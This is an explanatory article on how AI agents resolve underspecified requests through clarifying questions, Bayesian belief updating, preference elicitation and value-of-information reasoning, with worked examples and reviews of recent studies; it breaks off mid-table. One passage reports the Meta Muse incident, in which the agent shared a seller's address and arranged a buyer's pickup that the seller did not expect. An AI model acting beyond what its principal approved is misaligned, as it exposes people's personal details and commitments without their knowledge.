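# Agents that find out what their principal wants before acting

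## What an agent does not know when it receives a request

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person, called its principal, though many studies and companies say "user". Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can also move files, send messages and place orders. Principals give their instructions in ordinary language and rarely spell everything out. For example, "clear out the old reports folder" could mean that the agent should archive the reports or delete them. If the agent archives reports the principal wanted deleted, only a small job remains, but if it deletes reports the principal wanted to keep, they may be impossible to recover.

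Such a request is underspecified: it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do the task as the principal wants. The principal's intent is what they want from the task, including goals, limits and preferences they left unsaid. A newly installed agent does not know, as a colleague of many years might, that nobody in the office ever deletes a report. Researchers in machine learning, decision theory and human-computer interaction give different answers to how the agent should find out and how much it should trouble the principal to do so.

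### Three kinds of missing knowledge

The agent can look up some of what it doesn't know. If it has access to the file system and the company's documents, it can check whether there are two folders with "reports" in the name, whether a backup exists, and whether the company has a rule about how long it keeps financial records. The principal might not know the answers anyway.

An agent asked to clear out old reports does not know whether "clear out" means archive or delete, or whether "old" covers everything before this year or only what predates the last audit. These are questions of intent, so only the principal can answer them for certain. The agent can still find hints by searching. For example, a principal who archived the previous year's reports last January probably wants the same again.

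The principal may also have preferences they have not yet formed. The folder may hold forty drafts alongside the final versions, and the principal may never have considered whether drafts are worth keeping. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* that this is common, because people often turn to AI systems before they have fully formed their goals. If the agent asks about the drafts, the principal will probably answer, but may make up the answer on the spot.

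The agent's best approach depends on which kind of gap it faces. Asking the principal whether a backup exists wastes their time. Searching the disk for the meaning of "clear out" produces a guess, which the agent may mistake for a finding. An improvised answer from the principal about drafts is harder to handle because it looks exactly like a considered one. An agent that stores it as a settled preference could keep applying it for months.

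### Four ways to proceed

The agent has four options for handling the folder, and it can combine them. It can ask a clarifying question, which is a question about the principal's intent, such as "Should I archive these or delete them?" It can look for the answer, for example in a written retention policy. It can infer the intent from the principal's behaviour, such as what they did with other folders. Or it can act on its best reading and let the principal correct it. A correction is anything the principal says or does after the agent has acted to fix a wrong reading, such as saying "No, I wanted those gone" or silently dragging the files back.

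An agent can learn what its principal wants by acting first and seeing the response, though this is easy to overlook. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that earlier work on clarification generally assumes the interaction ends once the assistant has acted. That assumption gives the agent only one chance, which makes asking look more attractive than it would if the principal could look at the result and object. In their model, the user can accept what the assistant did or correct it.

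Learning from corrections works only if the principal notices the mistake and somebody can still undo it. Archived reports can be restored, but deleted ones can be recovered only from a backup, so the agent has good reason to check for a backup before doing anything else.

The best option depends on how probable each reading of the request is, how much harm acting on a wrong one would do, and how much trouble asking a question would cause.

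### Belief and Bayesian updating

In the technical sense used here, an agent's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the principal's possible intents. Bayes' rule states how the belief should change when evidence arrives. The agent multiplies the old probability of each intent by the probability that a principal with that intent would have said or done what the agent observed. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

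Suppose the agent starts with a 70% probability that the principal wants the files archived and 30% that the principal wants them deleted, because most people in this office archive. It then finds a message from last week in which the principal complained that the drive was almost full. Suppose someone who wanted the files deleted would have written that message with probability 0.6, and someone who wanted them archived on another drive would have written it with probability 0.2.

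| Intent | Belief before | Probability of the complaint, given this intent | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Delete | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The two products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The agent was fairly confident in one reading, but after one remark it finds the opposite reading slightly more likely than not, which is a poor basis for deleting anything.

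An answer to a clarifying question is stronger evidence of the same kind. Suppose the agent asks, and the principal replies "delete them". Suppose also that a principal who wants deletion would give this reply with probability 0.98, and one who wants an archive would give it with probability 0.02, perhaps after misreading the question. The agent's probability that the principal wants deletion then rises from 56% to about 98%.

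Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this rule to a whole conversation, updating the belief after the opening request and after each answer and correction. Nobody can do this exactly, because people can express far too many intents in language to list. Their system, REVOIR (short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), therefore uses a short list of candidate intents written as text. A language model proposes the candidates and then rates how consistent each one is with the conversation so far, and the ratings serve as weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the alternative, weighting by the probabilities a language model assigns to strings of text, is often affected by features that don't change the meaning, such as typos or the length of the text.

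A belief built this way is rougher than it looks in the table. The weights come from a model's ratings, not from counted frequencies, and an intent missing from the list gets no weight. If the agent considers only archiving or deleting the reports, but the principal wants them handed to a successor, new evidence only moves probability between two wrong answers. REVOIR lets the language model propose new candidates during the conversation, which should help if the right one is among them.

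### Language agents and simulated users

Most of the agents in recent experiments are language agents. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text in response to text. A language agent connects such a model to tools. The model reads the request and writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. This repeats until the task ends.

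Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, contrasts a chatbot, which helps draft an email reply, with an agent, which can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the response without step-by-step instructions. The model can write a clarifying question, but nothing in the loop requires it to, and Jo and colleagues argue that current training methods encourage such questions only weakly.

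To test whether agents ask well, researchers need many conversations, and they need to know what the principal wanted in each one. Human volunteers are slow and expensive, and nobody can inspect their intent directly. Researchers therefore often use a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that plays the principal in training or testing. They write an intent into its instructions and withhold that intent from the agent.

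One experiment by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues uses CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each paired with a set of conditions that represent the different things the asker could have meant. A simulated user answers the agent's questions according to one true meaning and accepts or corrects the agent's answer. The researchers then compare the final answer with the correct answer for that meaning.

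REVOIR also has a simulated user inside the agent. Before deciding whether to ask, the agent samples one of its candidate intents, has a language model write the reply that a person with that intent would give, and works out how well it could act on the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made this internal user different from the one in the test so that the agent would not have a perfect model of the user it was talking to.

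In these experiments, the simulated user always answers the question it is asked, while a real principal may be in a meeting or may answer a different question. Any annoyance is represented only by a penalty for asking, which the experimenter chose. The simulated user also has a settled intent from the first turn because someone wrote it in advance. These experiments can therefore measure how well an agent uncovers an existing intent, but they can reveal very little about preferences that a principal has yet to form.

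### Agents with access to email and money

When a program only drafts text, a user whose request was misread can usually just ask again. In the autumn of 2026, two large companies began offering consumers agents whose mistakes can have more serious consequences. Meta (2026) describes its agent Muse, which it launched in the United States in September, as able to send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf. Muse also remembers and acts on details that the person mentioned only once. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December.

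Agents sometimes start work without a request. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will find ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. The agent notices the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Most people would be glad of the $300, so the agent can safely infer that the user wants it. But when the task involves a folder of old reports or a message to a relative, an agent that acts unprompted has less evidence of what the user wants than one that received even an ambiguous instruction.

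Both companies rely on approvals to limit the damage. According to Meta, Muse asks for the user's approval before it takes a sensitive step, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users of Dots choose what the agent may do on its own and can redirect or pause it. Unlike an answer to a clarifying question, an approval establishes only that the principal permits an action. People can permit an action without having said what they want from it or where it should stop.

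Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, in Muse's first month, Matt Robb had it handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, but Robb did not realise that anyone was coming. At the time of the report, Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

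A later account, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, favours the explanation that Muse had authorisation. Robb had a standing setting that let Muse reply to messages, but he expected another approval before a visit. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left with nothing. If this account is right, Robb wanted to hear about visits beforehand but had never said so, and Muse could have found this out by asking a single question.

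Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports Meta executives' view that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. Someone must still decide which actions count as sensitive, which again means guessing what the principal would mind.

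### Six views and three disputed points

Researchers have proposed six main approaches to underspecified requests:

- In active preference elicitation, the agent learns the principal's preferences before it acts, choosing each question so that the answer reveals as much as possible.
- In value-of-information reasoning, the agent asks only when knowing the answer should improve the result by more than the question costs.
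- In an assistance game, the agent and the principal share one goal that only the principal knows at the start, and the agent treats everything the principal does as evidence about it.
- Developers can train models to ask, by rewarding them for how a whole conversation turns out instead of for the next reply alone.
- The agent can act on its best reading straight away and rely on corrections, which makes sense where mistakes are cheap to notice and undo.
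- The agent can help people form their intent, on the view that there is often no finished intent for it to discover.

The choice among these depends largely on three disputed points. The first is whether today's agents ask when an answer would help them. The second is how much time, attention and patience people need to answer their questions. The third is when a question changes what a person wants or will accept, instead of revealing it.

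## Learn the preferences first: active preference elicitation

Supporters of active preference elicitation want the agent to learn what its principal wants by asking only a few questions before it acts. The agent chooses each question based on the answers it already has, unlike a passive learner, which works from whatever instructions or examples a person happens to supply.

The case for asking first begins with people's difficulty in describing what they want. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that people cannot fully inspect their own preferences and rarely foresee the unusual cases in which their instructions will go wrong. For example, a reader who tells a recommendation system that they enjoy articles about tennis may want news of the professional circuit or advice on improving their serve. An agent that notices both readings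 can ask one question to find out which is right, so the reader doesn't have to anticipate the confusion. On this view, the agent should be responsible for finding out what a request leaves unsaid.

Each question takes some of the principal's time, so the agent needs a way to judge which questions are worth asking.

### Measuring what a question reveals

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a belief is. If the agent gives probability p(θ) to each possible preference θ, the entropy of its belief is

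H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

where the sum runs over all the possible preferences. The unit is the bit. A belief that puts all its probability on one preference has an entropy of 0, two equally likely preferences give 1 bit, and each further doubling adds another bit.

An answer changes the belief, and the information gain is the resulting drop in entropy. Since the agent has to choose its question q before it hears the answer y, it averages over the answers it might receive, weighting each by its probability:

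EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | y, q)

This average is the expected information gain. Choosing the question or experiment that maximises it is a standard statistical method called Bayesian experimental design. The basic idea goes back to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley.

Suppose the agent with the old reports folder considers four preferences equally likely: archive or delete, with either meaning of "old". Its belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The agent is choosing between two questions.

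| Question | Possible answers | Preferences left | Expected entropy left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I archive the reports or delete them?" | Archive (1/2), delete (1/2) | 2 or 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Should I delete everything from before this year?" | Yes (1/4), no (3/4) | 1 or 3 | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

For the question in the lower row, a "yes" leaves no uncertainty, but a "no" leaves three equally likely preferences, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The chance of a "no" is three in four, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, and the expected information gain is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. An agent that first asks about deleting everything has a one-in-four chance of learning the preference immediately, but it needs 2.25 yes-or-no questions on average, while an agent that halves the possibilities each time always needs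 exactly two.

People also misread questions and press the wrong button. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions whose answers are wrong with probability ε. If p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The agent's uncertainty about the answer it will hear includes some that comes only from the errors, and the formula subtracts that part. With one answer in ten wrong, the question that splits the four preferences evenly falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and the lopsided one falls from 0.81 to 0.41. Small error rates therefore have a large effect on how long the questioning takes. An agent choosing among 1,024 equally likely preferences needs ten perfect answers, but about 19 at best if a tenth of them are wrong.

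### Learning from comparisons

Robotics researchers were using this kind of questioning before language models could hold a useful conversation. They wanted a robot to learn a reward function, a formula that scores each way of behaving by how much a person would like it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues noted in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) that people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or easily put a number on it, but they can watch two trajectories and pick the better one.

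The robot describes each trajectory by a few features, such as speed and distance from other cars. It assumes the person's score for a trajectory is a weighted sum of those features, so learning the preferences means learning the weights. It starts with a belief over possible weights, repeatedly asks the person to choose between two trajectories, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each choice.

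For the update, the robot needs to know how likely a person with given weights would be to choose each option. A common formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Someone who scores both options equally picks at random, and the choice becomes more reliable as the gap between the scores grows.

For example, a car can overtake (trajectory A, with speed 1 and safe distance 0) or stay behind (trajectory B, with speed 0 and safe distance 1). The robot considers two kinds of passenger equally likely.

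| Passenger | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A | Belief after the passenger chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Cautious | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

After one answer, the robot puts the probability that its passenger is in a hurry at 86%. A real system updates its probabilities in the same way over many candidate sets of weights, then looks for the next pair of trajectories to show.

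Sadigh and colleagues chose that pair by a rule called volume removal, which treats every possible set of weights as a point in a space and picks the comparison whose answer should eliminate as much of that space as possible. They proved a bound on the number of questions needed. They report that, in a driving simulation, the robot reached the desired reward function faster than with methods that did not choose questions actively or did not generate new trajectories to compare. They also tried the method with real people.

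However, according to *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, later researchers found that the volume-removal problem was ill-posed and identified cases in which it failed. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed using information gain instead and rewrote it in a form that shows the difference. The expected gain equals the robot's uncertainty about which option the person will choose, minus the person's own uncertainty when choosing. If the robot shows two identical trajectories, it cannot predict the choice, but neither can the person, so the gain is zero.

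In the overtaking question, the robot is 0.98 bits uncertain about what the passenger will choose, but 0.68 bits of that comes from the passenger's own wavering, which leaves only 0.30 bits of information about the weights. Maximising information gain therefore steers the robot towards questions that people find easy to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments, and information gain needed significantly fewer questions. Letting people answer "about equal" greatly improved volume removal, but information gain still learned faster.

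Some limits remained. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that a single comparison provides at most 1 bit of information, and that a weighted sum of features is too simple for many preferences. The researchers also had to choose the features in advance, which is manageable for a car on a motorway, but nobody has a ready-made list of features for a person's taste in reading.

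### Questions written by a language model

Language models removed the need for such a list, because a model can write a sensible question about almost any subject and interpret a free-form answer. Li and colleagues called their version generative active task elicitation. They prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to question a person, then had it predict the person's decisions from the transcript.

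The study tested three styles of question. In one, the model invented a specific case for the person to judge, such as whether they would want to read an article on fusion cuisine. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions about general tastes. In the third, it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why.

The experiment covered three subjects: which online articles a person would read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The researchers recruited 388 people and assigned 19 to 31 of them to each combination of method and subject. Each participant spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description of their preferences, and then judged new cases. Li and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each of these judgements. They also tracked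 how this probability rose minute by minute, so that a method scored higher if it learned early.

Asking questions led to better predictions than having no information about the person in all three subjects, although for email addresses the gain was statistically significant only when the model invented cases. The questioning methods did better than people's own written descriptions in seven of ten settings when speed counted and in six of ten when it did not. Yes-or-no questions did better in every setting, but the group judging the theft of bread was too small to establish significance. Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

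The written descriptions are also evidence that people describe their preferences badly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People who had described their taste in articles first rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

These results come from small groups in the United States and from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to generate the most informative question it could and relied on its choice, without calculating information gain.

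### Language models combined with Bayesian selection

In the experience of Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), language models were decent at producing varied questions but poor at picking the most useful one. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* therefore separated the two tasks. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions about a set of products and judged, for each question and product, whether "yes" or "no" would be consistent with the product's description. A short calculation then picked the question that should leave the least entropy.

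The evaluation used 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of one type, such as phone cases or HDMI cables. One product was chosen at random as the target, and GPT-4 also played the shopper. With calculated selection, the agent did better after three questions than GPT-4 did after four, whether GPT-4 asked whatever it thought best or reasoned about each question first. Ten equally likely products carry 3.3 bits of entropy, so four perfect yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the target, and little uncertainty remained with any of the methods by the fourth question.

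No human took part, and the shopper wanted exactly one product. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, put a similar division of labour in front of real people, and allowed for preferences that come in degrees. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter in the subject at hand, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
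2. The system sets up an initial belief about how much weight the person gives each feature, allowing a wider range of weights for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers comparisons between two options with two features each, and selects the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns that comparison into a question in ordinary language, with an invented example article for each option.
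5. The system updates its belief with the Bradley–Terry model and returns to step 3.

OPEN can't compute the update exactly, so it keeps a sample of imaginary people, which Handa and colleagues call personas, each with a particular set of weights. After each answer, it gives more importance to the personas who would probably have made the same choice, then draws a new sample around them.

Handa and colleagues divided 255 people among six versions of the experiment, with 39 to 48 in each. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. OPEN predicted these choices better than the alternatives, again on a measure that rewarded learning quickly. It did worse when GPT-4 wrote the comparisons without calculating their information gain, and when people had to interpret the bare lists of features themselves. One of these people reported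 being "thoroughly confused".

The researchers also separated the effect of the questions from the effect of how the answers were used. Accuracy fell when GPT-4, rather than OPEN, made the predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions. GPT-4 predicted far better from answers to its own open-ended questions than from either kind of comparison, including those OPEN had selected as most informative. A person explaining what they like to read can convey much more than the one bit that a comparison gives. OPEN's advantage therefore came partly from keeping an explicit record of the weights, which its rigid question format made possible.

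### Planning ahead and mixing kinds of question

All these systems pick the question that looks best right now, but that question can lead to poor follow-ups. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a program that plans over whole sequences of comparisons. The program treats the answers so far as a position in a game and the next comparison as a move. The number of possible sequences grows too fast with length to examine them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from the Go program AlphaGo. It simulates many runs of questions and answers, returns more often to the opening questions that have gone well, and asks the question whose simulated runs reduced its uncertainty most on average.

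Each simulated answer requires another belief update, so Wang and colleagues developed an approximation that takes less than a second. In tests on real and artificial datasets, the planned questions reduced uncertainty more than questions chosen by simpler rules in the same number of rounds. The tests involved no people. The method also assumes that the participant's preferences stay the same, which may not hold if people are still forming them as they answer.

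*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, September 2026) addresses the rigid format instead. The system can ask the principal to compare two options, say which of two considerations matters more, or say whether they have a firm rule. It also accepts free text. All the answers update a single belief, represented by 200 weighted candidates. For a remark such as "I love volatility", a language model scores how strongly it bears on each dimension of preference, and the system converts the scores into an update of limited size.

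GUIDE also starts from evidence about people in general. To test it on investments, Tiwari and colleagues searched a national survey of American investors for patterns, such as whether people who own cryptocurrency tolerate more risk. A developer can inspect, edit or reject each pattern before it affects anyone's starting belief.

The researchers tested the system on five kinds of simulated investor, with 50 runs for each kind and 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, which is how much worse the recommended portfolio was for the investor than the best one available. After one round of questioning, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, another recent system. After five rounds it had fallen to 0.038, more than 90% below both.

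GUIDE's lead over OPEN is weaker evidence for its way of asking questions than it seems. GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A version of GUIDE restricted to comparisons also started at 0.279, almost exactly the same as the full system, whereas versions without the survey-based beliefs or the step for discovering new dimensions started above 0.44. Most of the early lead therefore came from those two components.

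Mixing question types also had a drawback. For two of the investors, the full system quickly reached low regret and then fluctuated, while the version restricted to comparisons kept improving and finished with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that late in the conversation, a different type of question could look informative but disturb an already accurate belief. In practice, GUIDE would stop asking before that point. The simulated investors also suited GUIDE, since they scored portfolios by a weighted sum much like the one it assumes. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with human investors to future work.

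### Better questions without better play

Grand and colleagues tested question asking in a cooperative two-player version of the board game Battleship, where they could calculate the value of every question and see what the player did with the answer. A captain tries to sink hidden ships on an eight-by-eight grid, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question. A spotter, who can see the whole board, answers. The captain has at most 15 questions and 40 shots.

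The researchers first had 42 people play 126 games in pairs. Pairs who asked more questions tended to hit more accurately, with a correlation of 0.68. Language models then took the captain's role, with GPT-5 as the spotter. The weaker models often asked questions that had no expected information gain, because the captain could already work out the answer. These made up 18.5% of the questions from Llama 4 Scout, a small model made by Meta, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o.

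Grand and colleagues fixed this much as Piriyakulkij and colleagues had. The model proposed up to ten questions, a program checked each one against a sample of boards that fitted the evidence so far, and the captain asked the one with the highest expected information gain. Useless questions almost disappeared. The average gain rose by as much as 0.227 bits per question, to 94% of the maximum possible with a spotter who answers wrongly a tenth of the time. But the models' targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, rose by only 0.021 to 0.026.

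Large improvements came once the program also chose the shots and decided when to stop asking and fire. It chose each shot by working out which square was most likely to contain a ship given all the answers. With all three aids, Llama 4 Scout's targeting score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, and its win rate against the human players rose from 8% to 82%. GPT-5, which scored 0.716 unaided, gained little from better questions or better shots. GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions a game, while the weaker models asked nearly all 15 they were allowed.

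Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models could not turn what they learned into good shots. Robert Hawkins, a Stanford linguist who took no part in the work, similarly says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing "Battleship"* (2026) that the real bottleneck is the reasoning agents need to make the most of the answers. This fits what Handa and colleagues found when GPT-4 had to make predictions from well-chosen comparisons. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well close the gap unaided, as GPT-5 nearly did.

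How far the result carries over to preferences is less clear. The rules of Battleship define exactly which boards are possible, and the spotter can see the ships. An agent asking about a principal's wishes has to guess what the possibilities are, and the principal may not have settled preferences to report.

### Information that the task does not need

The main objection to active preference elicitation is that expected information gain measures how much uncertainty an answer removes, but not whether that uncertainty affects the task. This objection would hold even if every agent made perfect use of the answers it received.

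Suppose the agent has decided to delete the old reports after saving a list of their names. It has no idea whether the principal would like the list sorted by date or by title, so asking would provide one bit of information. It is 98% sure that nobody needs the reports for a lawsuit, so asking about that would provide only 0.14 bits. An agent that maximises information gain therefore asks how to sort the list, even though the principal could fix the wrong order with a click, while deleting reports needed for a lawsuit could make them lose the case.

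Supporters can reply that the agent should measure its uncertainty about something closer to the decision. GUIDE partly does this by scoring questions on how much they reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, so it ignores preference differences that don't change the ranking. But the ranking covers all 75 portfolios, so an answer that settles which of two bad ones is worse still counts as information, even though the investor will buy neither. To avoid such questions, the agent has to consider what it would do differently after each answer and how much better the result would be, which is the value of information.

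## Ask only when the answer is worth its cost

In a 1961 textbook, the decision theorists Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed a way to score questions by their effect on a decision. Ronald Howard named the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it from Howard to language research, where Rao and Daumé used it in 2018 to rank clarifying questions. Several groups have since built it into agents.

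### What an answer is worth

The calculation needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is for the principal. If U(θ, a) is the utility of action a for a principal with intent θ, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ p(θ) U(θ, a)

An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that asks first can pick a different action after each answer. The value of information of a question q is the difference between the two:

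VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

Here y ranges over the possible answers, and "max" means the best available action. The agent then subtracts the cost of asking and asks only if the result is positive.

Suppose the principal wants the old reports archived with probability 0.7 and deleted with probability 0.3. The right action is worth 10. Archiving by mistake is worth 6, because the principal can still delete the reports later, and deleting by mistake is worth −40.

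| Action | Principal wants an archive (0.7) | Principal wants deletion (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |
| Delete | −40 | 10 | −25 |

If the agent acts without asking, it archives the files, for an expected value of 8.8. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it always takes the right action, for a value of 10, so the answer is worth 1.2. If asking costs 1, the agent should ask, since 9 is better than 8.8. If asking costs 2, it should archive the files without asking.

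Asking is worth 1.2 points because an agent that acts without an answer has a 30% chance of losing 4 points. The −40 doesn't affect this value, because an agent that had to guess would never delete. A safe default therefore lowers the value of asking, however bad the alternative is. Without a safe default, asking is worth much more. If a privacy law required the principal to destroy the reports they want deleted, archiving those by mistake might be worth −20. Acting now would then yield only 1, and asking would be worth 9.

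Wrong answers reduce a question's value more than they reduce its information gain. With the utilities in the table, the agent should delete only if it is more than about 93% sure that the principal wants deletion. If one answer in ten is wrong, hearing "delete" raises the agent's confidence from 30% to just 79%, so it archives whatever the answer is. The question is therefore worth nothing, even though it provides 0.46 bits of information. If only one answer in fifty is wrong, the question is still worth only about 0.5.

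A perfectly reliable answer is also worthless if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Suppose the principal wants to free space on the drive for either photographs or videos, with equal probability. Asking which one it is would remove one bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.88 bits the agent would gain from asking whether to archive or delete. But the agent would do the same thing with the reports either way, so the value of information is zero.

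In theory the value of an answer can't fall below zero, because an agent that updates its belief correctly can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for an agent that has the same actions available before and after it asks. Language models don't always update correctly, so an answer can mislead them.

### Horvitz's calendar assistant

Office software raised a version of this problem in the 1990s, when researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that acted automatically or better tools for people to control directly. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, so that either the software or the user could take the next step. Its twelve principles include reasoning about uncertainty over the user's goals, taking the user's attention into account when timing help, and asking about key uncertainties while considering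 how much a needless question would bother the user. The software should also be easy to dismiss and keep learning from what the user does.

Horvitz tested these ideas in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each of these actions has one utility if the user wants to schedule something and another if they don't. Horvitz scales utilities from 0 to 1. The following values are invented to illustrate the method.

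| Response | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.7p, asking has 0.8, and opening the calendar has 0.2 + 0.8p. Doing nothing is best below a probability of about 29%, opening the calendar is best above 75%, and asking is best in between.

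These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the utility of an unwanted action drops from 0.2 to 0, LookOut needs to be 80% sure before it acts. A missed chance to help is worse for a user in a hurry. If the utility of wrongly doing nothing drops from 0.3 to 0.1, LookOut should start asking when it is 22% sure. Users could set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

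When LookOut couldn't identify a particular day and time in a message, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user, on the principle that doing less correctly is better than doing more and having to undo it. Horvitz also found, from data on several users, that people spent more time on longer messages before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

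In this scheme, the designer or user supplies the utility of asking. The value-of-information formula instead calculates that utility from what the agent would do after each answer, which matters once an agent can ask thousands of different questions.

### Three rules for when to ask

Many systems use a simpler rule: they keep asking until their certainty about the principal's intent reaches a threshold. That threshold is hard to choose. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned one for each model they tested, on a scale from 0 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (certainty). For Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the best threshold was 0.25 when the agent's answer ended the conversation and 0.85 when the user could correct it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the corresponding values were 0.85 and 0.65. Letting the user correct the answer therefore raised the best threshold for one model and lowered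 it for the other, which would have been hard to predict without tuning.

A calibrated set of options replaces the hand-picked threshold with one that comes with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed this rule for robots that plan with a language model. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method works as follows:

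1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.
2. Beforehand, the researchers collect about 400 situations in which they know the correct step, and record the model's confidence in it each time.
3. From these records they choose a cutoff that the correct step should clear in, say, 90% of new situations.
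4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

This technique, called conformal prediction, keeps its guarantee even when the model's confidence scores are poor, but poor scores leave more options on the list, which leads to more questions. The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the recorded ones and that people answer correctly. In simulations and on real robots, Ren and colleagues reached the promised success rates with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared against.

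But a 90% success rate counts all failures equally, whether the robot picks up the wrong plastic bowl or puts metal in the microwave. In the folder task, suppose the agent is about to delete the reports and is 98% sure nobody needs them for a lawsuit. Deleting the reports has a utility of −1,000 if they are needed and 10 if they aren't. Keeping them has a utility of 10 if they are needed and 6 if they aren't. The expected utility is therefore −10.2 for deleting and 6.1 for keeping, compared with 10 for acting after a reliable answer. The table compares the three rules, assuming a threshold of 90% certainty, a cutoff of 0.25 for the set of options, and that each question reduces utility by 1.

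| What the agent does not know | Belief | Uncertainty threshold | Calibrated set | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
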